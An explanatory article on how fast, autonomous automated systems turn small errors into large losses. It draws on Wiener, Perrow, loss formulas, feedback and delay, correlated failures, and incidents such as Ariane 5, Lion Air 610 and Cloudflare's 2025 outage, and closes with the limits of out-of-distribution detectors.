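# Speed versus control in automated systems: how fast, autonomous action turns small errors into large losses

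## What is the conflict between acting fast and keeping control?

Speed and control conflict whenever people let an automated system act without waiting for their approval. Programs trade shares, set prices, block network traffic and fire defensive weapons this way because a slower system would miss the trade or the incoming missile. But an error in the program or its data takes effect as quickly as a correct decision, and the program repeats it until somebody notices and stops it.

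In a hypothetical case, a small online shop sells headphones that cost it $42.50 a pair. Every few minutes, a program reads the supplier's price file, adds 20 percent, posts the result as the shop's price and confirms any new orders. One morning a misplaced decimal point in the file changes the cost to $4.25, so the program posts a price of $5.10. Bargain websites spread the news, and orders arrive at 40 a minute. The owner is out and doesn't check her phone for ninety minutes. By then the program has confirmed 3,600 orders at a loss of $37.40 each, or about $135,000 in total. The program did not malfunction; it handled these orders just as it had handled every order in the previous year. A shop assistant pricing the headphones by hand could have made the same mistake, but the queue would have made him suspicious after he had sold a few pairs.

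Machine speed means action too fast for a person to review each step before it takes effect. Even the shop's modest program acts at machine speed, because at 40 orders a minute a reviewer would have a second and a half for each. Latency is the time between an event and a system's response to it, perhaps a tenth of a second for the program and ninety minutes for its owner. Action rate is the number of consequential actions a system takes per unit of time. A system can have low latency without a high action rate. An airbag responds within a fraction of a second, but most airbags never fire. In the shop, the program's action rate multiplied by the owner's latency produced 3,600 bad sales.

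A person is in the loop if she approves each action, on the loop if she watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if she does neither. The shop owner was out of the loop for those ninety minutes, though she would probably have described herself as on the loop because she had the sales figures on her phone.

She could approve each order herself. At ten seconds an order, she would have had time to notice the $5.10 price and catch the error at the first sale. But if the shop usually takes 2,000 orders a day, she would spend about five and a half hours approving them, and some customers would leave while they waited. Approving price changes instead would take far less work, but a rival whose program changes prices within seconds would take sales from her while each change waited for her approval. In other settings, requiring approval would make the system useless. A car's anti-lock brakes,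 for example, release and reapply pressure several times a second, too fast for the driver to approve each change.

The risk of letting a system act fast without checks is easy to underrate because almost every day passes without a loss. Speed brings small gains every day, while a loss is rare and its size depends on how long the error goes unnoticed. An owner who judged the pricing program by its first year would conclude that checking it was a waste of time.

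### Speed, autonomy and reach

Speed is often only part of the trouble when people call such a system "too fast." Speed is how fast the system acts, autonomy is about whose approval it can act without, and reach is how much one action can affect. The shop's owner could have changed any one of these without changing the others. With a limit of one sale a minute, the ninety minutes would have cost her about $3,400, but the limit would also turn away more than a quarter of the orders on an ordinary day. If the program had run at full speed but needed her consent to change a price by more than a third, she would have lost nothing, provided she read the request properly. If she had given it only 200 pairs to sell, she would have lost at most about $7,500, however long she was away.

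Anti-lock brakes are fast and autonomous, but they affect only one car. A central bank committee takes weeks to decide on interest rates, yet a mistake can be very expensive because the decision affects so many people. The harm a system can do therefore depends not only on its speed but also on what it may do without approval and how widely its actions reach.

### Wiener's warning about timing

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw the problem of timing early. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore change its course whenever they like. One of his counterexamples was a checkers program that learned from past games and could beat its programmer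 after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

Wiener argued that even if people might eventually understand any machine, they may do so only after it has finished its task, when their criticism comes too late to matter. A stop button does not solve this, because human control depends on feedback, and a person needs to know what state the machine is in before she has any reason to press the button. Wiener compared her to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about his body's position. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

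Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. As in the headphone shop, nothing happens quickly by the clock, but the owner is ruined because he learns the results too slowly to keep up with production. Wiener concluded that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. He applied this to science as a whole, and warned against assuming that people do better the faster they put new powers to use.

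Wiener argued from analogies and imagined cases, without measurements, so his article shows that the problem can occur but not how often. His remedy is also partial. He said that where people cannot interfere in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. Being sure of the purpose would not have prevented the pricing program's error, because the program had the right purpose but used a wrong number.

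### The time scales in seconds

A person waiting for a light to come on takes about a quarter of a second to press a button in response. Humans can't react much faster than that, even with one expected signal and one possible response. A driver who meets an unexpected obstacle takes about one or two seconds to brake. A modern stock exchange's computers match one electronic order with another in less than a thousandth of a second.

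Working out what has gone wrong takes far longer than reacting to it. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where much of a reactor core melted in 1979, the instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. About two hours into the accident, a newcomer had the insight that saved the rest of the core, according to the sociologist Charles Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. The table shows how many actions a program running at 1,000 actions a second would complete in each of these times. The first three rows are order-of-magnitude figures.

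| Event | Time in seconds | Actions completed at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange matches an electronic order | less than 0.001 | less than 1 |
| A person presses a button at an expected signal | about 0.25 | 250 |
| A driver brakes for an unexpected obstacle | 1 to 2 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Someone finds the fault at Three Mile Island | about 7,200 | 7.2 million |
| The owner of Wiener's bottle factory learns that he should have stopped | about 16 million | 16 billion |

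The two-hour figure comes from a single case, at a plant with unusually confusing faults. Many diagnoses take minutes, and Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Even so, diagnosis offers more room for improvement than reaction time. Halving an operator's reaction time would prevent 125 actions, while halving a two-hour diagnosis would prevent 3.6 million.

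### Perrow's theory and its critics

Three Mile Island led Perrow to a general theory of accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1999; first published in 1984), Perrow asked how a few trivial failures could together wreck a system that had a backup for each. Three Mile Island had four such failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could have dealt with any of the four on its own.

Perrow's answer rests on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers never planned and the operators may be unable to see. In a tightly coupled system, one step triggers the next with no time to intervene. The steps come in a fixed order, no step can wait until someone attends to it, and only one route leads to the goal. There are few spare supplies or staff. Designers must build in every buffer and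 substitute beforehand, because nobody will have time to improvise one.

Perrow argued that either property alone is manageable. A university is full of unplanned interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, but people understand how it fails. When a system has both properties, a small failure spreads before anyone knows what the problem is, and the operators' attempts to help may make it worse. Perrow called the result a "normal" accident, in the sense that it is normal for people to die even though each person dies only once. He thought such accidents were rare but inevitable, because they follow from the way the system works.

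By this standard, the headphone shop did not have a normal accident. Its program was tightly coupled, with no pause between file, price and sale, but the failure was simple and anybody could explain it afterwards. Perrow would have classed it as a component failure, a type he considered far more common and preventable. In fast automated systems generally, tight coupling is enough to turn a simple error into a large loss. Interactions that are hard to understand can make the loss larger, and Perrow's entry lists global financial markets among the newer systems that may be prone to them.

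Perrow argued that people choose tight coupling because it can give the most economical operation and the highest throughput. But it also creates a dilemma for whoever is in charge, because fast, fixed processes require immediate decisions from the top, where somebody can see the whole system, while unexpected interactions require decisions from the operators nearest the fault, who may be the only people able to make sense of it. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both at once.

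A group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations do. In the mid-1980s, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, they began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran hazardous technology under time pressure and hardly ever failed. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reported on American aircraft carriers. Before each landing, crews must set four engines to the weight and speed of the incoming plane so that the cables on deck can stop it. The carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, with about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship listen as crews make and repeat the settings, ready to react to anything out of place. Although the ship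 has a steep hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has a duty to halt flight operations at once if he sees danger, without asking anybody, and nobody punishes him if he is wrong.

This is good evidence that training, cross-checks and the freedom to stop work can keep errors rare in dangerous work, but it applies less well to systems that act at machine speed. During heavy flying, a carrier's crews make between 600 and 1,000 engine settings a day, so a dozen listeners can follow them all. A program taking 1,000 actions a second would reach that daily total within a second.

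Perrow was unpersuaded for other reasons. His encyclopedia entry cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and found the high-reliability view inadequate. But as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a long list of near misses without a catastrophe can be read as evidence of either good luck or effective defences.

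Leveson and colleagues, who approach safety from engineering, think both camps misused the idea of coupling. Perrow assigned a degree of coupling to whole industries, and he admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred it partly from how often each industry had accidents, which would make the theory circular. His chart also fits the accident record badly, since it places commercial aircraft among the dangerous systems, but they rarely crash. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as dangerous factories that Perrow's scheme should have rated safe, but this is a mistake, because he lists them among the complex, tightly coupled systems. The Berkeley group cited air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that people run safely. Leveson and colleagues answer that it is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what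 passes between them, and kept enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake before it does harm.

The most useful correction for anyone who builds or buys a fast automated system seems to be that tight coupling is largely a design choice, and designers can choose less of it. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that they often don't, because looser designs tend to be less efficient, sometimes too inefficient to do the job. For example, the miles of empty air between aircraft give a controller time to correct a mistake, but they also limit how many aircraft can land in an hour.

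## How does a small error grow before anyone stops it?

In the simplest case, an error grows by repetition alone. A program makes the same mistake at a steady pace, every mistake costs the same, and the total is a product of three numbers:

loss = action rate × cost per wrong action × exposure time

Exposure time is how long the error keeps acting. The headphone shop's loss of about $135,000 came from this kind of multiplication. Dollar figures from here on are invented for illustration unless they come from a named source. A program that takes 1,000 wrong actions a second at $1 each loses $600,000 in ten minutes, while a clerk who makes one $1 error a minute loses $10.

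The action rate in this formula counts only the wrong actions, so a partial failure loses money more slowly than a total one, but people usually take longer to notice it. If one action in a hundred goes wrong and nobody notices for a day, the same program loses $864,000, more than it would lose in ten minutes of getting every action wrong. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a Google engineer's guide to risk analysis, gives as a typical risk a software release that breaks a small set of requests and goes undetected for a day.

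### What exposure time consists of

Exposure time is the time it takes to detect, diagnose and stop an error. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, a paper by Google engineers, works through the example of a service that must run 99.99 percent of the time, which allows 53 minutes of failure a year. About half of that is set aside for failures in other services it depends on. Dividing the rest among the expected outages leaves 17 minutes for each: two for the monitoring system to raise an alarm, five for the on-call engineer to start investigating, and ten to get the service working again. Any delay in monitoring uses up some of those minutes. If the logs arrive five minutes late, as in one of Sachto's examples, so does every alarm based on them.

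In a real outage, diagnosis can take much longer than detection. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file disrupted Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites. According to the timeline published by its chief executive (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*), the first errors reached customers at 11:28 and an automated test caught them at 11:31. The engineers at first suspected an attack, because good and bad versions of the file were going out in turn and the network kept recovering and then failing again. A workaround reduced the damage at 13:05, but they were not confident that the file was to blame until 13:37. They stopped its spread at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Detection therefore took three minutes, diagnosis just over two hours, and restoring most traffic another 53 minutes.

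When Google's cloud services failed around the world on 12 June 2025, diagnosis was quicker than recovery. According to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, engineers had an off switch ready about 25 minutes after the outage began and finished rolling it out within 40, but one large region took about two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

A faster alarm would have saved Cloudflare three minutes at most. Engineers can sometimes postpone the diagnosis instead. Sachto recommends first reversing the latest release or sending traffic elsewhere, then looking for the cause once users are no longer affected. That works well when there is an obvious change to reverse, but Cloudflare's trouble began with a change to database permissions, which few people would have connected with failing websites.

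### When the error feeds itself

So far the error has done damage at a constant rate. With positive feedback, the effect of an error strengthens its cause, so the rate itself rises. Suppose that losses start at a rate r and grow in proportion to their current size, at a growth rate g. After t minutes the loss rate is r × e^(gt), and adding this up over an exposure time T gives

loss = (r / g) × (e^(gT) − 1)

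If the rate doubles every minute, g is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693 per minute. In the table, the program again starts at $60,000 a minute.

| Exposure time | Loss at a constant rate | Loss if the rate doubles every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $60,000 | $87,000 |
| 5 minutes | $300,000 | $2.7 million |
| 9 minutes | $540,000 | $44.2 million |
| 10 minutes | $600,000 | $88.6 million |

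Stopping after five minutes instead of ten saves half the money if the rate of loss is constant, and 97 percent if the rate doubles every minute. With doubling, half of the $88.6 million is lost in the last minute. A program that starts at a tenth of the speed loses a tenth as much in any given time, but it needs only a little over three more minutes of doubling to lose as much as the faster program had.

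Growth also makes alarms seem more effective than they are. Suppose an alarm goes off when losses reach $1 million and the staff need five minutes to respond. If losses accumulate at a constant rate, the final loss is $1.3 million. If the rate doubles every minute, the alarm goes off sooner, in less than four minutes, but the loss reaches about $35 million before the staff stop the program. Because the loss rate grows 32-fold during those five minutes, the alarm would have to go off at about $41,000 or less to keep the final loss under $4 million.

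Two booksellers on Amazon built a loop of this kind by accident in 2011. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one seller's program set its price for a textbook on fly genetics at 99.83 percent of its rival's price, while the rival's program charged 127 percent of the first seller's. Each rule is harmless alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, until it reached $23,698,655.93 and one of the sellers noticed. A book that started at $100 would pass that price in 53 rounds, which would take more than seven weeks at one round a day and less than a minute at one round a second. If the rival had matched the first seller's price exactly, the multiplier would have been 0.9983 and the price would have fallen slowly.

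In computer networks, the usual feedback loop is a retry storm. A program that gets no answer in time sends its request again, which is sensible when the fault is brief. But if the server is slow because it is overloaded, the repeated requests add to its load. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a server that can handle 300 queries a second and normally receives 280. A brief disturbance delays the answers, so programs send every query twice and the load rises to 560 a second. The server then stays overloaded after the disturbance has passed. The paper also cites a survey of 22 failures that outlasted their triggers, drawn from 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures.

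Removing the original cause may therefore not end the exposure. Cloudflare had a mild version of this problem after it restored the good file. A backlog of login attempts, combined with retries, slowed its customer dashboard from 14:40 until engineers added capacity at about 15:30. Trading programs can also form loops, when one program's sales lower the price and trigger sales by another.

### When a correction arrives too late

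People often try to correct a system while it keeps running, which can make things worse if they act on old information. *Uses, simplifications, and elaborations of negative feedback oscillators* gives the example of a badly designed hotel thermostat that overheats the room before it shuts the heater off, then lets the room get far too cold before it turns the heater on again.

The standard model in control theory is the equation x′(t) = −k × x(t − τ), where x is the error, x′ is how fast it changes, k is the strength of the correction and τ is the delay. For example, a trading program holds 1,000 shares too many. Each second, it sells half the excess shown in its latest report, so k is 0.5 per second. If it holds too few, it buys by the same rule.

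Suppose the reports are four seconds old. The program sells 500 shares a second and reaches its target after two seconds, but the report still shows an excess of 1,000, so it sells another 1,000 shares before the reported figure begins to fall. After six seconds it is 1,500 shares below its target. Then it buys for too long, and after about 13.5 seconds it holds about 2,080 shares too many, roughly twice its original error, and the swings keep growing. With reports two seconds old, the program overshoots by 500 shares, then by about 240 in the other direction, and gradually settles. With reports half a second old, it approaches the target without crossing it.

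The product kτ determines which of these outcomes occurs. Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, showed that the error settles only if kτ is below π/2, about 1.57, and overshoots once kτ exceeds 1/e, about 0.37. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes the same three ranges: a smooth return to zero, swings that die away, and swings that grow without limit. In the share example, kτ is 0.25, 1 and 2 for the three delays. The program would start to overshoot at a delay of about 0.74 seconds, and its swings would grow without limit beyond about 3.1 seconds.

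At the upper boundary, the error swings forever without growing or shrinking, like the curve cos(kt). The slope of that curve is −k × sin(kt) = −k × cos(kt − π/2), so it fits the equation when kτ = π/2. The correction is then a quarter of a cycle late and pushes hardest just as the error passes through zero. The lower boundary comes from testing an error that shrinks smoothly, e^(−at). This fits the equation only if a × e^(−aτ) = k, and the left side can never be larger than 1/(eτ), so the error cannot return smoothly to zero if kτ is above 1/e.

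Correcting a persistent error harder is a mistake when information is delayed, because the system tolerates less delay when k is larger. The operator can wait for fresher reports or correct more gently, but gentler correction takes longer. With a delay of four seconds, the fastest return without overshoot requires k to be about 0.09, and the error then shrinks by roughly 63 percent every four seconds. The equation assumes that the delay is fixed and that the program does not account for its own recent actions. A program that kept a running count of the shares it had already sold would avoid most of the overshoot. Halting the program would too, because it would stop reacting to old reports, but the existing error would remain.

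### Copies that fail together

Running many copies of a program multiplies the rate at which it acts, and the loss on a bad day depends heavily on whether the copies fail at the same time. Suppose 100 shops use pricing programs that each go wrong one day in a hundred, at a cost of $1,000. The total loss averages $1,000 a day whether or not the failures coincide. If the failures are independent, about one shop has trouble on a typical day. If all 100 programs fail together because they read the same supplier's file, the shops lose nothing for months and then lose $100,000 in a day. A supplier who has to compensate them would owe that whole amount at once.

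Shared causes also undermine backups. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, a paper by Google engineers, considers three copies of a data store, each available 99.9 percent of the time. If the copies fail independently, all three are down only one-billionth of the time. The engineers add that in practice "the correlation is never zero", so the real figure is much worse. For example, if one failure in ten has a cause that hits all three copies, they are all down about one ten-thousandth of the time, 100,000 times as often as if they failed independently.

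The faulty file at Cloudflare helps the company's software recognise automated visitors, and Cloudflare sends out a new version every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. The software could accept up to 200 entries and normally used about 60. On 18 November duplicate entries pushed the file past the limit, and every machine in the network received it. Google had released its new program code one region at a time, but this gave no protection because the faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy data arrived. When that data came, it reached every region within seconds, according to the incident report quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025).

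Buying from different suppliers may be only a partial remedy, because their products may share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. Some of the answers to those questions may have leaked into the models' training data.

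It is debatable how much of this agreement is excessive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of the excess can fall almost to zero when the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence. For instance, if a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, even strangers would often agree on it. The distinction matters for judging whether the models have become too alike. It matters less for the size of a loss, because a thousand programs that make the same mistake at once do the same damage whether they share a flaw or were independently misled by the same problem. These studies measured answers to questions, so they show that a second model is a weaker check than it looks, but not how often such systems would fail together in use.

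### Actions that nobody can undo

The cost of a wrong action depends partly on whether it can be reversed. Suppose 95 percent of the 600,000 wrong actions in the opening example can be reversed for five cents each, and the rest cost the full dollar. The loss falls from $600,000 to $58,500. But the reversals also have to be automatic, because a clerk who took one minute for each would need 9,500 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work, to undo what the program did in ten minutes.

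*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever makes the repair must already have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The headphone shop meets the first two, since the owner knows the old price and can restore it. It fails the third because 3,600 customers have bought headphones. She could cancel the orders, but that would be compensation rather than restoration, because the shop would still face refunds and angry reviews.

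Undoing an error can also cause harm. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when somebody else edits a file after a program has changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. A procedure that merged the two sets of changes kept both when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes for later. These were small tests with artificial files, but the difficulty is general. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work people build on it, so the harm per wrong action tends to rise with exposure time. Losses can then grow faster than in the simple formula, even without a feedback loop.

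### Where the formulas fail

When a system repeats an error, each repetition rarely does the same amount of harm. A program that sells a large holding of shares pushes the price down, so its later sales lose more money than its earlier ones. In other cases the first errors do the most harm. For example, once a confidential document has gone to one rival, sending it to a second may add little.

The loss also cannot keep doubling indefinitely. If the doubling in the table continued for 20 minutes, the loss would reach about $91 billion, more than almost any firm has. The program would run out of stock, credit or buyers long before then. *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation* (2012) examines the delayed logistic equation, which describes growth that is nearly exponential at first and is then held back by a limit. The exponential formula is therefore useful for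 the early minutes but badly misleading later, and people watching the early minutes cannot easily tell where the limit is.

Finally, the program loses $600,000 only because all 600,000 of its one-dollar errors go the same way. If each error were equally likely to gain or lose a dollar, independently of the others, the gains and losses would mostly cancel, and the total would typically end up within about $800 of zero. A program with a misplaced decimal point repeats the same mistake every time, while a tired or distracted person makes mistakes in many directions.

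## Why does software fail to notice that its inputs or situation are wrong?

The headphone shop's program accepted a cost of $4.25 because it was a positive dollar amount in the right column of the file. The owner would have compared it with the previous day's $42.50, but nobody had programmed the software to do so.

Software can fail to notice that its inputs or situation are wrong for several reasons. Its input may be false, or a true value may fall outside the range its designers allowed for. It may follow a sound rule in a situation its designers did not foresee, or rely on a single sensor that has failed.

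### False news

At 1:08 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, posted a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. In three minutes the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1 percent and recovered within five minutes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare*. The Associated Press (2013) issued a correction at 1:12 p.m. and reported that oil prices and government bond yields had also moved.

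A trading program that checked the sender would have found nothing wrong, because the message came from the agency's own account. Newsday reported that some traders blamed automatic trading for the fall and the rebound, though this was their impression rather than a measurement.

A false report in 2025 lasted longer. On the morning of 7 April, shares were falling because of President Donald Trump's new tariffs. At 10:11 a.m., an X account with fewer than 1,000 followers claimed that Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had spoken of a possible 90-day tariff pause, according to Newser's *How an Errant Headline Caused Markets to Surge*. Two minutes later, an account with 850,000 followers repeated the claim, according to PolitiFact. CNBC then aired it while trying to explain why the market was rising, and the news agency Reuters published it based on CNBC's headline, NBC News found.

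The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 after the White House denied the story, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. The gain began three minutes before the first post reporters could trace, so part of it may have had another cause. Trading software probably picked up the claim, but here too nobody has shown how much of the buying was automatic.

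A program that required three sources before buying would soon have found three, all traceable to the same post. CNBC aired the claim to explain the rising market, which spread it further. The Associated Press could disown its own tweet within four minutes, but in 2025 journalists first had to find out where the story came from, although the market news site ForexLive had warned at 10:14 that its source was unclear.

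### A true number that did not fit

Correct data can do as much damage as false data. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 39 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software in the guidance unit that converted a value related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer. Such an integer can't be larger than 32,767. The software came from the older Ariane 4, on which the value stayed within that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the value became too large and the conversion failed.

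The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and partly because they reasoned that those values had physical limits or a large safety margin. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal speed. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

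The calculation was useful only before lift-off, when it helped to align the guidance unit. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because that had let Ariane 4 crews restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989.

### A sound rule in the wrong situation

The rocket could have survived the failed conversion. In the board's view, the rule for handling errors was fatal, because it required the system to report the error, record it and shut down the processor. This rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, such as a worn-out component, because the faulty unit switches itself off and the backup takes over.

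Here the fault was in the software, and the backup unit ran the same software and measured the same motion. It had already shut down for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. When the main unit also shut down, it sent a diagnostic code, which the rocket's flight computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow. It began to break apart little more than two seconds after the guidance units stopped.

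Both units were working properly when they switched themselves off, and the board thought they could have kept supplying their best estimate of the rocket's position in the air. A market rule can also work for years and then fail in the same way, as happened in the 2010 flash crash with a selling program that set its pace by trading volume alone.

### One faulty sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wing loses lift. Software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) lowered the nose automatically when the measured angle was too high, but it used only one of the two sensors, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*.

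On 29 October 2018, as Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta, its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21 degrees, and they continued to differ until the recording ended. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the events second by second. At one point the left sensor read 18 degrees nose up and the right one 3 degrees nose down, and the flight-control software, MCAS, acted on the left sensor's reading.

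In the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down about every 15 seconds. The captain used the electric trim to bring it back up each time, until he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. In the final 50 seconds of the timeline, automatic commands moved the tail's stabilizer toward nose-down for about 23 seconds, and the first officer moved it back for about 10. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, a false reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed.

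Seconds after the Lion Air aircraft lifted off, other software on board warned the pilots that the left and right airspeed readings disagreed, and soon afterwards that the altitude readings did too. KNKT attributed the same two warnings on the previous day's flight to the faulty angle sensor. But MCAS was not designed to stop when such a warning appeared. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, KNKT listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors.

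### Why nobody had written the missing check

The missing check usually looks obvious after an accident, but beforehand it is one of very many possible checks, each of which takes time to design and test. The Ariane engineers did better than most because they identified the right type of error, although they misjudged one variable.

Tests can miss this kind of fault if they come from the same specification as the software. The inquiry board found that a ground test with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault. But the specification did not include the flight path, so the supplier was not required to test for it. Other engineers simulated many complete flights, but they replaced the two guidance units with software models that did not contain the error.

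A backup that runs the same program as the primary system lacks the same checks, as Ariane 5's did. Having a second team write the backup separately would help with coding mistakes, but less with an omission from the specification, since both teams would work from the same document. The inquiry board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct, the opposite of the assumption behind the shutdown rule.

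### How a learned model detects unfamiliar inputs

A machine learning model that sorts images into categories will, by itself, pick a category for anything it receives, even though a model that learns from examples might also learn what normal inputs look like without anyone listing every abnormal one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other. Developers therefore add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which the field calls out-of-distribution inputs.

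The detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is. One common score uses the model's confidence and treats an input as unfamiliar if even the most likely label gets a low probability. Another measures how far the model's internal representation of the input is from those of the training examples. The developers then score familiar examples that they kept out of training and choose a threshold higher than, say, 99 percent of those scores. In use, any input that scores above the threshold triggers an alarm, a refusal or a request for human review.

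A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also stops more familiar ones. Developers can set the rate of false alarms using familiar examples alone. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains that setting the rate of missed cases would require samples of the unfamiliar inputs, which developers lack.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, measured how often detectors accept unfamiliar images as familiar. They photographed nuts, grains and other small objects falling through a prototype of an industrial sorting machine, trained models to recognise certain foods, and tested 22 detectors on images of everything else. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that two of the detectors accepted when the threshold let 99 percent of familiar ones pass, averaged over four sorting tasks and two types of model.

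| Unfamiliar images | Best detector | Simple confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 54.6% | 87.8% |
| Non-food objects, such as glass and stones | 36.9% | 82.5% |
| Artificial images, including imitations of camera faults and corrupted data | 2.4% | 79.7% |
| Unrelated photographs | 0% | 75.8% |

The best detector rejected every unrelated photograph but accepted more than half of the foods that did not belong. With a stricter threshold, which rejects one good item in twenty, it still accepted 36 percent of the other foods and 20 percent of the non-food objects. In one test at that setting, it accepted 58 percent of cigarette butts as almonds. Larger models did not clearly perform better.

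Li and colleagues think that better scores won't fix this problem. A confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which of its labels applies, and a distance score measures whether the input produces unusual features. Neither measures whether the input belongs to the kind of data the model learned from. They trained a model on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Classifying the training images didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, so the model's representations of the two largely overlapped. The distance score rated a random dog image as more unusual than a random image from the known classes only about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

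Published results may also overstate how well detectors work. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examined detectors that researchers had tuned on samples from the same unfamiliar dataset they used for the test. The reported scores rose as the tuning became more elaborate, but performance on a dataset left out of the tuning did not. A good average can also hide very poor results on one dataset. In the audit of 17 image collections in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the method with the lowest average error did very badly on ImageNet, one of the field's standard collections. Buyers would learn more from testing a detector on their own inputs than from its ranking.

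Some detectors fail by flagging almost everything. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a distance-based detector for language models flagged 98.4 percent of harmless texts in Swahili. Adding just 20 such texts to its training data reduced the figure to 7.6 percent. The fix is easy, but someone first has to discover that the detector fails on Swahili.

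An alarm also does little to speed up diagnosis. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores that detectors gave to several kinds of odd image, including altered versions of familiar pictures and pictures of unrelated things. The scores separated odd images from normal ones well, but the scores for different kinds of odd image overlapped heavily, so they were a poor guide to what was odd about an image.

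### When most alarms are false

Even a far better detector runs into trouble when errors are rare. Suppose that a system takes 10 million actions a day and 100 of them are wrong. A detector catches 99 percent of the wrong actions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of the correct ones. Each day it produces 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. In general,

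share of alarms that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of actions that are wrong, d is the share of wrong actions that the detector catches, and f is the share of correct actions that set off a false alarm. In the example p is 0.00001 and f is 0.001, a hundred times larger. Catching every wrong action would add just one true alarm a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

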